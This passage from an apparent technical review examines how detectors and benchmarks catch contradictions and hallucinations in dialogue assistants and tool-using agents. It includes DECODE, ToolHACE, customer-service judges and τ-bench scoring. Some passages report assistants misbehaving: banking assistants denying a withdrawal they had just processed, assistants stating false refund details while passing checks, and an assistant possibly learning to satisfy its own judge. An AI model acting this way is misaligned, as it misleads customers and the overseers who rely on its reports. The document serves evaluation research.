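In another conversation, the driver asks "can i have the address" without naming a place, but the earlier turns show that the driver means a restaurant called Tai Pan. BART detected neither a QI nor an HI in the reply, which contained both.

To understand the request, a detector needs coreference resolution, the linking of expressions that refer to the same thing. The driver doesn't mention the place at all, as in CGIM's hotel example, so there is no word to link. Longer conversations make this harder because they contain more places the driver could mean. If the assistant has mentioned four restaurants, the driver may want the address of any of them, not necessarily the most recent.

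Qin and colleagues also tested BART with all earlier turns removed, keeping only the driver's current request, and its scores for QI, HI and KBI all fell. The drop for HI is unsurprising, since BART had no history to compare the reply with. The drop for KBI is more informative because BART still had the records. It is consistent with the semantic-graph result, where removing the coreference chains also lowered the F1 for KBI. The experiment shows that earlier turns are useful, but because it removed the whole history at once, it doesn't show whether a long history does harm.

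### One utterance at a time

A detector can compare the reply with each earlier utterance separately instead of reading a long history as a whole. *I like fish, especially dolphins* introduced a dataset, DECODE, and tested this method on it. To build the dataset, crowd workers continued existing conversations so that the last utterance contradicted something the same speaker had said before, and marked the utterances it contradicted.

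The researchers trained RoBERTa in two ways. One version read the whole conversation as a single text. The other paired the last utterance, uₙ, with each earlier utterance by the same speaker, uᵢ. It estimated the probability of a contradiction for each pair and kept the highest:

score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

The detector flagged the last utterance if the score was above 0.5. A developer can also use the pair with the highest score to locate the conflict.

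| Test conversations | Accuracy, whole conversation | Accuracy, separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by crowd workers | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Chats between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Crowd workers' contradictions, with the contradicted turns removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

Reading the whole conversation worked better on material like the training data and much worse elsewhere. For the last row of the table, the researchers removed the inconsistency by deleting the turns that the last utterance contradicted. The whole-conversation detector still flagged 66% of these conversations. It had evidently learned to recognise the kind of last line that crowd workers write when asked for a contradiction. A classifier trained on CI-ToD's planted errors could learn to rely on similar cues.

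The models in this experiment date from 2020 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current language models. The problem with checking pairs of statements separately is more lasting, because it comes from the missing context. In CGIM's hotel example, the assistant recommends the Clement Hotel and later gives the address of Hotel Keen. Both statements can be true, so the pair contains no contradiction. A detector can find the error only if it also reads the driver's request for "the address". DECODE's pairs leave out the other speaker's turns, and the paper acknowledges that the method can't follow a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker said.

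*VISTA* (2025) gives another example, in which a chatbot says its brother lives out of town and also that its brother lives in the city. The two claims alone could describe two brothers, but the conversation shows there is only one. In one comparison, adding the conversation to VISTA's input raised its F1 by 61.2 points. Context didn't make every detector reliable. One set-up in the same test caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but its precision was only 51.9%. Flagging all 500 conversations would have given a precision of 50%, because half of them contained a contradiction.

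### False alarms add up

Because the pairwise detector keeps the highest score, an additional utterance can raise the score but never lower it. Each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent. With 30 earlier utterances, the share of consistent replies that it flags is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

| Earlier utterances | Consistent replies flagged, 1% error per pair | Consistent replies flagged, 0.1% error per pair |
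|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

To keep false alarms at 1% of replies over 30 comparisons, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3,000 pairs. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an oddly worded reply may seem to contradict several earlier utterances at once. A 1% false alarm rate per pair would affect anywhere from 1% of replies, if the errors all fell on the same ones, to 30%, if they never overlapped. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold above 0.5, but the detector will then miss more real contradictions.

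In ordinary chats, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. *I like fish, especially dolphins* describes 764 conversations between people and chatbots, in which 381 of the 8,933 utterances were contradictions. The best pairwise detector caught 74.3% of the contradictions, but only 23.9% of its flags were right, so it caught about 283 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. The whole-conversation version with the same training caught only 50.1%, with a precision of 17.1%. However, these chats averaged only about 12 utterances, and pairwise comparison would lose some of its advantage in longer ones. A constraint solver that checks a dialogue turn by turn faces the same problem.

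Dividing a long text can still be worthwhile if the detector combines the parts well. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, split long inputs into parts that a small encoder such as BERT could read, then combined the information from them. On their test, their detector was more accurate and much faster than detectors based on large language models.

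### When a conflict is a change of plan

Suppose a user moves a restaurant booking from Friday to Saturday, and the assistant confirms Saturday. A pairwise detector may flag this reply because it conflicts with the earlier confirmation of Friday. Like the constraint solver with the changed taxi booking, the detector needs to know which statements still hold:

| What happens | What holds now | What a detector should flag |
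|---|---|---|
| The user moves a booking from Friday to Saturday | Saturday | A reply that confirms Friday |
| The assistant says a clinic is 2 miles away, then corrects this to 3 miles | 3 miles | A later reply that returns to 2 miles |
| The user wants a quiet restaurant, then asks for live music | Unclear | A reply that follows one wish without asking about the other |

The facts can also change without anyone making a correction. A clinic that was 2 miles from a moving car may be 3 miles away ten minutes later. In CI-ToD the records stay fixed throughout a conversation, so the two distances can't both be right. A detector in a real car would need to account for when the assistant gave each distance.

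*SKG-Eval* (2026) stores a conversation's statements as a graph and removes those the user has replaced. In its example, a user asks to change a coffee slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind" because that suits a decaf line better. A filter removes the old slogan from the comparison, so the detector treats the new one as an update rather than a contradiction.

"Please change the slogan" is an easy case because the user announces the revision. Wang and colleagues, who described the family trip with a late-night jazz show, also tested whether models could recognise conflicts that users don't announce. The models had to classify each new request as normal, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. Kimi K2.6 recognised 55% of the implicit conflicts and GPT-5.5 only 11%. In the cases that the researchers examined more closely, models often mistook implicit conflicts for normal dialogue.

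The conversations averaged about three turns, so length can't explain these misses. Some may be due to a lack of suitable training. After training on 2,487 synthetic examples, the small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged an F1 of 79.5% across the three categories, compared with 72.3% for Kimi K2.6.

A good test should score a detector on ignoring legitimate changes as well as on finding contradictions. *TWIST* (2026) proposes a benchmark that pairs each contradiction with a similar passage that contains none, such as one where the speaker openly admits a change of mind. In one conversation, a speaker named Caroline says she would never move back to Europe, then mentions 13 sessions later that she is applying for jobs in Stockholm. A detector that flagged every mention of Sweden would catch this contradiction but wrongly flag the matching passage.

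When a detector keeps a record of what is currently true in a conversation, one mistake in that record can affect every later verdict. If the detector records Saturday as Sunday, it will reject each correct confirmation that follows. If it has a 99% chance of updating its record correctly at each turn and cannot repair mistakes, the record has only a 74% chance of being right after 30 turns.

### Planted errors in agents' work

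An assistant that carries out a task in many steps leaves a long record, called a trajectory, for a detector to read. The trajectory contains the user's instructions, the assistant's reasoning, its calls to outside programs and the results. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether 14 language models could find errors in trajectories as part of a benchmark called HaluCheck. They planted an error in one turn of a real trajectory, for example by having the assistant misread a result, and adjusted the later turns to fit. About half the trajectories in the test contained an error, so guessing would score about 50%.

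| Measure | Best in English | Best in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging whether a trajectory contains an error | 72.4% (GPT-5.4) | 64.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Accuracy in finding the first wrong step | 76.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 68.1% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |

In Chinese, the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%, no better than guessing. Some test cases were faulty, but too few to explain these scores. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged 84% of the planted changes in the Chinese trajectories valid. Even if the remaining 16% left the trajectories free of errors, a perfect detector would score about 92%.

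The scores for finding the first wrong step overstate how well models trace errors, because they cover only the faulty trajectories that a model had already flagged. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best score in Chinese, about two-thirds, but its accuracy in judging whether a trajectory contained an error was 46.1%, so its score doesn't mean that it can trace two-thirds of all errors to their source.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of trajectories and to later steps depending on earlier ones, but they didn't vary length on its own. They limited long trajectories to 8,192 tokens and broke the results down by the type of error and how obvious it was. Among the faulty trajectories they flagged, the models found the first wrong step in 56.0% on average when the error was obvious and in 45.4% when it was subtle.

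A comparison with HaluCheck's test on factual passages also gives little support to the length explanation. The trajectories were longer, but at least 8 of the 14 models scored higher on them than on the English passages. The two tests also differ in other ways. A model must know the facts to check a passage about a musician, whereas a trajectory contains much of the evidence needed to judge it.

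### Sorting conversations by length

In *AgentHallu* (2026), models found the step responsible for a hallucination in 29.9% of trajectories with up to 5 steps, but in only 11.4% of those with 11 or more. Much of this decline could be because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from. A random guess would have at least a 20% chance of being right with up to 5 steps, and at most about a 9% chance with 11 or more.

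The models also became worse at judging whether a trajectory contained any hallucination, which the number of choices doesn't explain. But long trajectories may come from harder tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that made an agent fail, shows a similar decline in accuracy, from 45.8% on trajectories of 11–32 steps to 17.2% on trajectories of 33–130 steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between length and accuracy in failures of automatically generated agent systems, but very long trajectories made the faulty step hard to find in failures of hand-built systems.

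*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) used GPT-4o to find misunderstandings in real conversations where people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The misunderstandings GPT-4o found began, on average, 35% of the way through the conversation, compared with 50% for those it missed. The paper suggests that later misunderstandings may depend on more context, but they may also be subtler.

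### Tests that control length

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding unrelated text while keeping the contradiction the same. The DECODE paper did this on a small scale by inserting two random utterances between the contradicting ones. It doesn't list this among the tests where the whole-conversation detector struggled, so the addition probably did little harm. But every conversation in this test contained a contradiction, which favours a detector that flags too much.

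In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested much greater distances. They inserted pairs of contradictory statements, up to about 101,000 words apart, into AI-written stories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then looked for contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence. The researchers also inserted consistent pairs to count false alarms.

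| Story length | Words between the statements | Contradictions found | Consistent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 0–9,300 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 6 |
| 20,000 words | 4,400–15,300 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 50,000 words | 4,500–46,800 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 words | 5,400–101,000 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |

Distance made no difference to the number of contradictions DeepSeek-V4-Pro found. This seems to depend on the model, because a weaker one in an earlier trial found 93% of contradictions in stories of 10,000–20,000 words and 53% in stories of 50,000–100,000. The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro might not find subtle contradictions over the same distances. It also flagged a quarter of the consistent pairs as contradictory, although 24 pairs are too few to give a precise rate or to show whether length affects it.

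Wan and Chen found a different problem when they asked a model to list every contradiction in a complete story. The average number reported rose from 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words to 9.3 in stories of 100,000, less than tripling while the text grew fivefold. They conclude that the model can't list all the contradictions in such a long text. A detector avoids this problem if it checks each reply as it comes instead of looking for all the errors in a whole transcript at once.

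The position of a contradiction can also matter. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) planted contradictions in lists of logical premises. Four small reasoning models found them more easily near the end of the list than near the beginning. Five models without reasoning training found none in either position, so position doesn't explain their failures.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems, not contradictions. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% when they came in the middle. An average over all positions would hide such a gap.

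*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a long conversation with an assistant. It kept the difficulty of the questions constant over many turns. The model's accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when it received the full history, but held up when it received a verified summary of the current state instead. Automatic measures of coherence and stability stayed level or rose as accuracy fell. The experiment did not test detectors, but a detector that reads the same history may also lose accuracy.

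Summaries can introduce errors too. Each time a model rewrites a summary, it may change "3 miles" to "about 2 miles", and a detector that relies on the summary will then reject the correct distance. Wan and Chen compared a story-writing system that rewrote a summary after every chapter with one that stored facts as separate entries and updated only the entries that needed changing. In 100,000-word stories written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system with separate entries produced 1.05 contradictions about what characters remembered per 10,000 words, compared with 2.09 for the other system. It could also search earlier chapters, so the way it stored facts may not account for the whole improvement.

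## Do detectors work on assistants that call tools?

When an assistant gets its data by calling a tool, such as a restaurant search or a payment system, a detector usually reads the tool's output instead of the whole database. This keeps the input short, but the detector's verdict depends on whether the assistant asked for the right data.

If a user asks how many Spanish restaurants there are and the assistant searches only for cheap ones, its count may be too low but will still match the tool output. A detector that also checks the tool call could detect the price filter that the user didn't ask for.

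Assistants can also use tools to act, and then misdescribe what they did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well banking assistants follow conduct rules. In a typical failure, a customer asked for a credit withdrawal after the allowed period. The assistant processed it, then told the customer that the period had expired. Two language models acting as judges agreed that the assistant had denied its own action in 26.1% of the 287 conversations where it broke a rule. A detector can catch this only if its input includes the assistant's tool calls.

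Leaving out part of the record also misleads people. In the same study, the human reviewer's first coding sheet and the first judge prompt both omitted an identity check that the bank's workflow had already run. The researchers later corrected nine of the reviewer's labels.

### Five labels

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a test for the last step of a tool call, in which the assistant turns the tool output into a reply. They assume that the assistant has already called the right tool. Each reply has one of five labels:

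| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply agrees with the tool output and answers the request | The tool returns a screen colour of 184, 147, 115, and the reply gives those numbers |
| Answer mismatch | The reply contradicts the tool output | The tool returns 17 "buy" ratings for Apple shares, and the reply says 30 |
| Overgeneration | The reply adds content that the tool output doesn't support | The tool returns only the green value of a colour, and the reply also gives red and blue |
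| Missing tool | The reply offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform | An assistant with only a weather tool offers to book a restaurant |
| Undergeneration | The reply leaves out something the user asked for | The tool returns two upcoming events, and the reply lists one |

Answer mismatch is close to KBI, with the tool output in place of the knowledge base. Overgeneration covers unsupported claims, such as promising a terrace that no record mentions, and undergeneration covers omissions. The scheme has no label for a reply that contradicts an earlier turn.

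"Correct" means only that the reply matches the tool's output. In the colour example, the user wanted to convert a print colour of 20% cyan, 40% magenta, 60% yellow and 10% black. The simplest conversion formula gives 184, 138 and 92, which differs from the tool's answer in two of the three numbers. Other conversion methods give other values, so the tool may have been right, but a detector that treats the tool's output as correct can't check this.

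### Three sources of errors

The researchers started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 tool-calling dialogues, and kept original answers as correct examples. They produced errors in three ways.

In the first, a language model edited a correct example. To create an answer mismatch, it changed up to three values in the tool output so that the existing answer no longer matched. To create a missing-tool error, it added an offer that the assistant could not carry out.

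The second method mostly used a program to delete values in the tool output or replace them with values from other calls of the same kind. The program changed either scattered values or a whole group, such as all the ratings for Apple. For missing-tool errors, a small model wrote a sentence about a tool from a different conversation.

For the third, four small open models wrote new replies to 2,500 of the dialogues. Two larger models labelled these natural replies. GPT-4o then reviewed the replies that both larger models flagged, plus 15% of those on which they disagreed.

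For many of the planted errors, the program therefore changes the data behind the reply and leaves the reply as it is. Because the program makes the change itself, it can mark the span, the exact stretch of text that is now wrong, without a human annotator. But the altered data can look odd. For example, a working tool is unlikely to return a screen colour with a green value but no red or blue, and a detector might learn to look for such gaps.

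The finished set has 37,135 training examples and 11,606 test examples, and 45% of the test examples are correct. Ten people reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type, with the lowest agreement on missing-tool errors. The researchers also kept a test example only if at least two of three language models confirmed its label, which probably removed some of the cases that are hardest for language models.

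### How the detectors scored

The main score is span F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. A marked span counts as correct if its overlap with the true span is at least 75% of the text the two cover together. If the wrong value is "184" and the detector marks "R=184", the two share only three of five characters, or 60%, which counts as both a missed error and a false alarm. A few extra characters matter less in long spans. This may be why prompted models scored only 51 to 56 on answer mismatches, which are often single values, but 74 to 78 on missing-tool errors, which are often whole sentences.

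The table also gives an average F1 for judging whole replies, which leaves out undergeneration. "Prompted" models had instructions but no examples.

| Detector | Span F1 | Whole-reply F1 | Undergeneration F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 65.5 | 64.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.8 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on Glaive | 47.3 | 56.0 | not reported |
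| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on PsiloQA | 44.0 | 55.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on HAD | 34.3 | 65.5 | 41.2 |
| ModernBERT-base, trained on ToolHACE | 65.5 | 94.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| The same detector on a Russian test | 73.8 | 46.6 | 0.8 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which differs from its text in three places. The text gives the best span F1 as 79.28, but the table has 78.95. According to the text, adding examples to the prompt sharply reduced every model's span score, but the changes in the table range from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.3. The text also describes undergeneration as a weakness of even the best detectors, although their scores in the table are above 90.

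The prompted models' main problem seems to have been false alarms. Each whole-reply score for an error type appears to be calculated from replies with that error and correct replies. If so, a detector that flagged every reply would score 31.3 for answer mismatch, 46.9 for overgeneration and 36.7 for missing tool. ModernBERT-base got exactly these scores after training on PsiloQA, so it must have flagged nearly every reply. The same calculation implies that GPT-4o caught about 94% of these three kinds of error but also flagged about 35% of correct replies, while the best detector trained on ToolHACE caught about 98% of the errors and flagged about 3% of correct replies.

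The prompt may have caused some of those false alarms. It classed an unrequested offer of help as a missing-tool error, but some correct replies in the test end with an offer that an available tool can fulfil. It also classed invented names and amounts as missing-tool errors, whereas many of them are labelled overgeneration in the answer key. A better prompt might therefore raise the scores, but prompted models had similar trouble elsewhere, including with the misread tool results that Qiu and colleagues inserted into agents' trajectories.

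On the Russian test, the best detector's span F1 fell by only five points, while its whole-reply score halved. The two scores can diverge because the span score covers only faulty replies whose error type the detector has identified. If the Russian test has the same mix of replies as the English one, the detector missed about two-thirds of the errors other than omissions, and most of those misses weren't counted in the span score. Ivanov and colleagues don't explain how they made the Russian test, so the two tests may differ in more than language.

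### Training on other data

Detectors trained on other collections all averaged a span F1 below 50. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents or data, PsiloQA contains answers to general questions, and HAD covers a range of writing tasks. None has an equivalent of the missing-tool error.

Results depended on the model as well as the training data. When trained on PsiloQA, ModernBERT-base had a span F1 of 5.2 and Qwen3.5-2B had 44.0. When trained on RAGTruth, Qwen3.5-2B judged whole replies better than any prompted model, so it had learned to recognise faulty replies but not to mark the faulty words as this test requires.

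Ivanov and colleagues conclude that detectors need training on tool-calling conversations. But training on Glaive, which also consists of tool-calling conversations with errors planted by the same procedure, gave a span F1 of only 47.3, compared with 79.0 for the same model trained on ToolHACE. One reason may be that 86% of the Glaive examples contained an error, so the detector had few correct replies to learn from. Another may be that a detector trained on ToolHACE also learns patterns specific to that dataset, which would not help a company with different tools.

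### "Would you like..."

The researchers found two such habits themselves. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a question beginning "Would you like". A detector could have found nearly all of them by looking for those three words, without checking which tools the assistant had.

They replaced the phrase with other wordings and added similar offers to error-free replies, along with tools that could fulfil them. Whether an offer to book a restaurant is an error now depends on the available tools, so the detector has to read the tool list.

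The second giveaway was length. Extra content made replies with overgeneration longer than correct ones, and replies with undergeneration were shorter. The researchers therefore paired faulty replies with correct examples that had exactly the same wording. For overgeneration, they added support for the extra content to the tool output. For undergeneration, they cut down the request and the tool output until the short reply was complete. Because both examples in a pair contain the same reply, a detector that reads only the reply can classify at most one of the two correctly.

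As a third precaution, the researchers removed training examples whose source dialogue also appeared in the test data, because one dialogue could produce both correct and faulty examples.

Any test set made by planting errors can have similar problems, including CI-ToD, where annotators rewrote replies as instructed. A simple check is to train a detector on the replies alone, without the evidence. If it still beats guessing, the replies contain clues that have nothing to do with the facts. Ivanov and colleagues don't report this test for the repaired version. The test also wouldn't find clues in the altered tool outputs. To find those, a developer would have to train a detector on the tool outputs without the replies.

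### Planted and natural errors

Ivanov and colleagues compared the types of planted errors with those in the small models' natural replies and judged the two mixes closely aligned.

| Error type | Planted errors in the comparison | All errors in the final test set | Errors in natural replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneration | 35.0% | 36.4% | 29.8% |
| Missing tool | 32.2% | 23.9% | 23.3% |
| Undergeneration | 22.2% | 20.8% | 32.7% |
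| Answer mismatch | 10.6% | 18.8% | 14.2% |

About 14% of the planted errors would have to change type to match the natural mix. The largest gap is in undergeneration (omissions), which is the most common natural error but only the third most common planted one. A company that chose a detector by its overall score on this test would give omissions too little weight.

The figures for "missing tool" are hard to compare because the models that labelled the natural replies used a different definition. They applied the label to factual content with no basis in the tool output, which overlaps heavily with overgeneration. Combining the two types avoids this problem, and together they make up 67% of the planted errors in the comparison and 53% of the natural ones.

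Another weakness of the natural labels is that the labelling models received at most 2,500 characters of each tool output, so a true statement based on data past that limit could have looked invented. The researchers counted 2,155 errors in 9,163 natural replies (23.5%), but the count is probably incomplete because GPT-4o reviewed only a small share of the disagreements.

Planted and natural errors of the same type may differ in how easy they are to detect, even if the mixes of error types match perfectly. A small model that misreads a table may pick the value from the next row, which is harder to notice than a random replacement. Separate scores for the natural replies would help to settle this, but the paper gives scores only for the whole test set.

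### A judge for customer service

Working systems use detectors to measure errors and to train assistants to avoid them. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, describe such a detector, called a judge, for live customer service at the technology company ByteDance. It checks for invented facts, misused search results, answers that don't address the user's question, and explanations that conflict with how the business works.

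The researchers trained the judge in repeated rounds. When it flagged a reply, a person checked the flag. Confirmed errors became training examples with a short explanation, and false alarms became examples of correct replies that are hard to recognise. When the judge passed a reply, general language models checked it too. The researchers kept the reply as an easy correct example if those models also passed it and discarded it if they didn't.

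This procedure corrects false alarms better than misses, because no person reviews an error that the judge passes. If the general models flag the error, the example is dropped from the training data. If they pass it too, the judge is trained to treat the reply as correct.

The judge was right on 82.6% of 5,000 human-labelled replies. The paper doesn't report how many of those replies contained an error or how the judge's mistakes divide into misses and false alarms. If only 10% of the replies contained an error, a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 90%.

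Gao and colleagues also used the judge to train the assistant. In the last stage of training, the penalty for an invented or misapplied claim was three times the maximum for most other faults. The hallucination rate on their benchmark fell from 38.6% to 19.7% during that stage. Without the penalty, the rate ended higher, at 32.7% according to the results table or 27.7% according to the text.

But the same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the assistant may have learned partly to avoid errors and partly to write replies that this judge accepts. The absolute score is also uncertain, because if all of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, it would flag at least 17% of the replies of an assistant that never made an error. Human checks provide better evidence. After the launch, people checked samples of live conversations every day and found a hallucination rate below 10%.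 The paper gives no human-checked rate for the previous assistant, so it doesn't show how much the rate improved.

### Checking a checker against people

*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that offer emotional support and can call 31 tools, such as maps and weather reports. A prompted language model checks each reply for places, times or events that came from neither the user nor a tool. When it finds one, a simulated user expresses doubt in the next turn.

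Three people labelled 150 replies, 50 each, to check this detector. Its precision was 0.89, its F1 was 0.82 and its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.70. These scores imply that it flagged 57 replies, 51 of them correctly, and missed 16 of the 67 that people considered hallucinated, or about a quarter. Each reply had only one human label, so the study can't show how often people would have disagreed with one another.

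### An auditor with rules of evidence

*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a voice assistant from two models. A fast model talks to the customer while a slower one calls the tools and passes back what it finds. The fast model can misreport that information or make something up while it waits. To detect these errors, the researchers gave a language model a detailed auditing prompt.

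For each reply, the auditor may use what the user has said, the results of earlier successful tool calls, and facts stated in the company's policy, and may do simple arithmetic with them. Later tool results don't count, because they could let a lucky guess pass. The assistant's earlier statements don't count either, so it can't support an invented claim by repeating it. The slower model's written answer is also excluded because it could contain errors.

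The auditor looks for replies that misstate a tool result or state an important fact without support. It must quote the offending words, and for a misstated result it must also identify the tool record, so that a person can check the verdict without rereading the whole conversation. It doesn't count omissions as failures, so it would pass most of what ToolHACE calls undergeneration. It also resolves doubt in the assistant's favour, which should reduce false alarms but increase misses.

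Another rule allows the assistant to repeat an unverified claim if it attributes the claim to the user. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) shows why this rule is needed. An earlier judge flagged AI agents for mentioning wrong facts even when they were only reporting another agent's mistake. When three new judges labelled the same outputs, the earlier judge's flags agreed fairly well with their labels for whether an output mentioned a wrong fact (kappa of 0.65 to 0.72), but much less with their labels for whether it asserted one (0.36 to 0.41).

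Yu and colleagues tried the auditor on a modified version of τ-Voice, a set of spoken customer-service tasks. The reported percentages fit a test of 100 conversations:

| Version of the assistant | Conversations with a hallucination | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-1.5, for comparison | 55% | 64% |
| SALMONN-duo after basic training | 83% | 57% |
| Further training, rewarded for completing tasks | 77% | 59% |
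| Also rewarded for accuracy and following policy | 62% | 63% |
| Also penalised for unnecessary calls to the slower model | 72% | 64% |

A conversation fails if the assistant makes even one false statement, including one it later corrects, so the error rate per reply could be much lower than the failure rate per conversation.

Rewarding accuracy reduced the rate from 77% to 62%, probably not by chance alone. The rate rose to 72% after the researchers discouraged unnecessary calls. That rise is less certain with only 100 conversations, but it would make sense if the fast model was answering more often without checking. The paper doesn't compare the auditor's verdicts with human labels, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

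The assistant often made false statements even when it completed the task. After basic training, it completed 57 of the 100 tasks and hallucinated in 83 conversations, so it must have done both in at least 40.

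## Do task-success benchmarks notice false statements?

An assistant can complete a customer's task and still make false statements, as Yu and colleagues' voice assistant often did. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would score such conversations as successes. τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the best-known benchmark of this kind, mainly checks what an assistant did. A false statement lowers the score only if it changes the outcome or causes the reply to omit required text.

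### How τ-bench scores a conversation

The original τ-bench (2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays a customer who might want to return an order or change a flight. The assistant gets a set of tools and a written company policy, and has to handle the request without breaking the policy.

A program scores each conversation after it ends. Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TD-Eval*, write the score as a product:

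r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the assistant's reply contains all the required information, such as a price, which the program checks by searching the reply for fixed strings. The assistant has to meet both conditions to pass.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools and can, for example, turn off a phone's airplane mode. It also allowed new kinds of checks, such as whether the phone has service or whether the conversation fits a description like "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but each task uses only some of the checks. Airline and retail tasks require the right database and the right information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). Telecom tasks are scored only on the final state,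 so a false explanation doesn't lower the score unless it stops the customer from fixing the phone.

### A correct database and a false reply

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to cancel an order for a lamp and asks how much the refund will be. The assistant cancels the right order, and the tool reports a refund of $54 to the customer's credit card. The assistant then replies, "I've cancelled your order. The $54 will be on your gift card."

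| Check | Required | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Order cancelled, $54 refunded to credit card | The same | Pass |
| Text in the reply | "54" | "The $54 will be on your gift card" | Pass |
| Reply compared with tool output | Credit card | Gift card | KBI |

τ-bench makes only the first two checks, so the conversation passes. Adding "credit card" to the required text would catch this reply, but not "The money will go to your gift card, not your credit card", which contains the required words and is still false.

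Acikgoz and colleagues found a similar case in τ-bench itself. An assistant told a customer that there were 12 T-shirts when there were 10, and the text check passed the reply. They explain that the correct number can appear elsewhere in a wrong answer, by coincidence or in an unrelated context.

Scores for MultiWOZ conversations have the same weakness. In another example from Acikgoz and colleagues, an assistant recommended a restaurant after the database had returned no matches, then corrected itself later. The conversation got full marks on both standard measures because they only assess the dialogue as a whole. These measures also commonly replace names and addresses with placeholders before scoring, so a wrong hotel name can go undetected.

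### Passing every time

An assistant that completes a task once may fail it the next time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If the assistant succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The formula therefore gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. For an assistant with 6 successes in 8 trials:

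pass^1 = 6/8 = 0.75

pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 = 0.21

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32 instead of 0.21. Because 0.75 is an estimate from eight trials and not the assistant's exact success rate, raising it to a power gives too high a result on average.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any group of four must include a success. Pass^1 matters most to a customer who contacts the airline once. A company that handles the same request thousands of times also needs to know whether the assistant can repeat its success.

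In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others most of the time.

None of this measures whether the assistant's statements are true. If it promises the gift-card refund in all eight trials, its pass^8 for the lamp task is 1.

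### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. On retail tasks it passed 6%.

The airline score was high because some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Saying nothing also leaves it unchanged. An assistant that refuses but invents a reason would also pass, as long as the task doesn't require specific text in the reply.

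Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can go wrong. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the skill the task is meant to test, as the empty agent did. It lacks outcome validity if the check gives the wrong verdict on whether the agent completed the task. Searching a reply for the right answer can give a wrong verdict, since the answer may appear after the word "not" or in a list of every possible answer.

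### When experts disagree with the verdict

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the verdicts of four benchmarks with those of experts. Three experts reviewed each record, including the tool calls and the final reply, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The benchmarks' verdicts differed from theirs in 92 of 496 cases:

| Benchmark | Method | Verdicts reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
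|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Checks of tool calls and final state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
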